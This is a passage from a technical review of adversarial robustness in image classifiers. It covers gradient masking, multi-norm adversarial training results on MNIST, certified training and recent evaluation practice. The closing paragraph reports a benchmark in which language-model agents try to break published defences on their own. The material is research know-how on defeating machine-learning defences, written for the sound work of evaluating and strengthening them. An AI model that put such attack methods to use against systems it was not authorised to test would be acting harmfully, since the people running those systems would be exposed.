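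- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds misclassified pictures that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit at all still fails on some pictures.

The FGSM-trained networks show the second symptom, and the binarised linear classifier shows the last. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence with none of these symptoms may still mask its gradients.

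### Masking from one norm to another

Even PGD training can mask gradients in a norm other than the one used for training. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network stayed fairly accurate under L2 attacks of size 4.5, but they tested it only with PGD. As the previous section described, an attack that used only predicted labels needed a median L2 perturbation of 1.4 to fool that network.

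Training on several norms at once did not fix this for an MNIST network. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained the network on gradient attacks in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. It resisted L-infinity attacks and seemed to resist L2 and L1 attacks, but its accuracy under gradient-free attacks was 52%. The network had learned cut-offs, which make gradients useless in the L2 and L1 norms, because this was easier than learning to withstand all three attacks.

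Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, measured the same effect with a broader set of attacks. They used 1,000 test digits and counted a digit as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in the column. They ran most attacks from ten random starts.

| Training | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | All attacks |
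|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| All three separate attacks | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| One attack that mixes the norms | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The last row is their own method. At each iteration of the attack, it tries one step suited to each norm, brings each result back within that norm's budget, and continues from the result with the highest loss. The attack can therefore switch norms partway, whereas the methods in the two rows above it run three attacks independently.

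Maini and colleagues also inspected the first layer of each network and found that networks with more filters that acted as cut-offs were more vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks. Training with the mixed attack had produced fewer of these filters. This is a correlation across a handful of networks, but it fits what Tramèr and Boneh found. Training with the three separate attacks was also unreliable. Nearly all of these networks were over 50% accurate against gradient attacks alone, and adding a single gradient-free attack caused most of the drop in accuracy. With that attack included, only a tenth of the settings they tried for the worst-of-three method gave more than 40% accuracy.

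Some of the loss from combining norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that some loss is unavoidable in an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features each vary widely at random around an average that leans very slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with averages of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages ±200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 reverses all these averages, so a classifier that relies on the sum is wrong about 98% of the time, but the strong feature barely changes. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature and defeat a classifier that relies on it, but can change the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh show that every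 classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label.

The theorem does not apply to digits, and the 58.4% on MNIST is much better than would be possible under such a strict conflict. The table still shows the trade-off, since no network matches all three specialised ones.

### What a fitted defence constrains

All of these failures have the same structure. Training on the pictures that an attack produces lowers the loss on those pictures, either by removing harmful perturbations or by making the attack miss them, and the training loss is the same in both cases. A defence designed to stop a known attack has the same weakness, because its success is evidence about the attack as much as about the classifier. Athalye and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that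 none does.

Testing attacks separately doesn't cover their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh considered an attacker who uses part of the allowed perturbation for one kind of change and the rest for another. For a linear classifier, mixing perturbations from two norms gains nothing over choosing the better one for each picture. But mixing L-infinity noise with a small rotation can be stronger than either alone, and they found the same in experiments on real networks.

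The argument has less force against certified training. Interval bound propagation lowers an upper bound on the loss over the entire budget, so the network cannot improve its result by causing a particular attack to fail. Its guarantee covers even attacks not yet invented, but only within the stated norm and budget. Maini and colleagues cite a later method by Croce and Hein that gives proofs for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms together. Multi-norm training offers no proof, but it requires the classifier to withstand a wider range of changes, and it raised accuracy on the combined test from 3.7% to 58.4%. Neither certified nor multi-norm training makes a classifier safe against changes outside its specification, such as a brightness shift that exceeds the budget.

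### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still tests FGSM-trained networks only with FGSM, a mistake made in 2014. Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained convolutional networks on four datasets, attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.1, retrained them on FGSM images, and judged the defence by attacking with FGSM again. That test cannot distinguish a robust network from one whose loss surface has curved so that the gradient no longer leads to effective attacks. The MNIST network was also only 86.22% accurate on clean digits, while ordinary convolutional networks reach about 99%, so its results are a poor guide to how the defence would affect an accurate network.

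More careful evaluations now adapt the attack to the defence. In the 2026 study of weightless networks by Coutinho and colleagues, for example, a search aimed at the cut-offs found weaknesses that transferred gradient attacks mostly missed. AutoAttack has made part of this work routine, but its gradient attacks do not adapt to operations without a derivative, so a defence that uses such an operation must still be tested with an attack designed for it.

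An expert has to spend time designing an attack for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this on their own, given a defence's description and code. The agent that did best on simplified defences written as exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the real research defences. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Real research code was evidently much harder to work with, and success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on it. These agents used models from early 2025, so the rates probably understate what newer models can do. Surviving such an agent is only limited evidence that a defence is robust, because the agent's failure may have more to do with the code than with the classifier.
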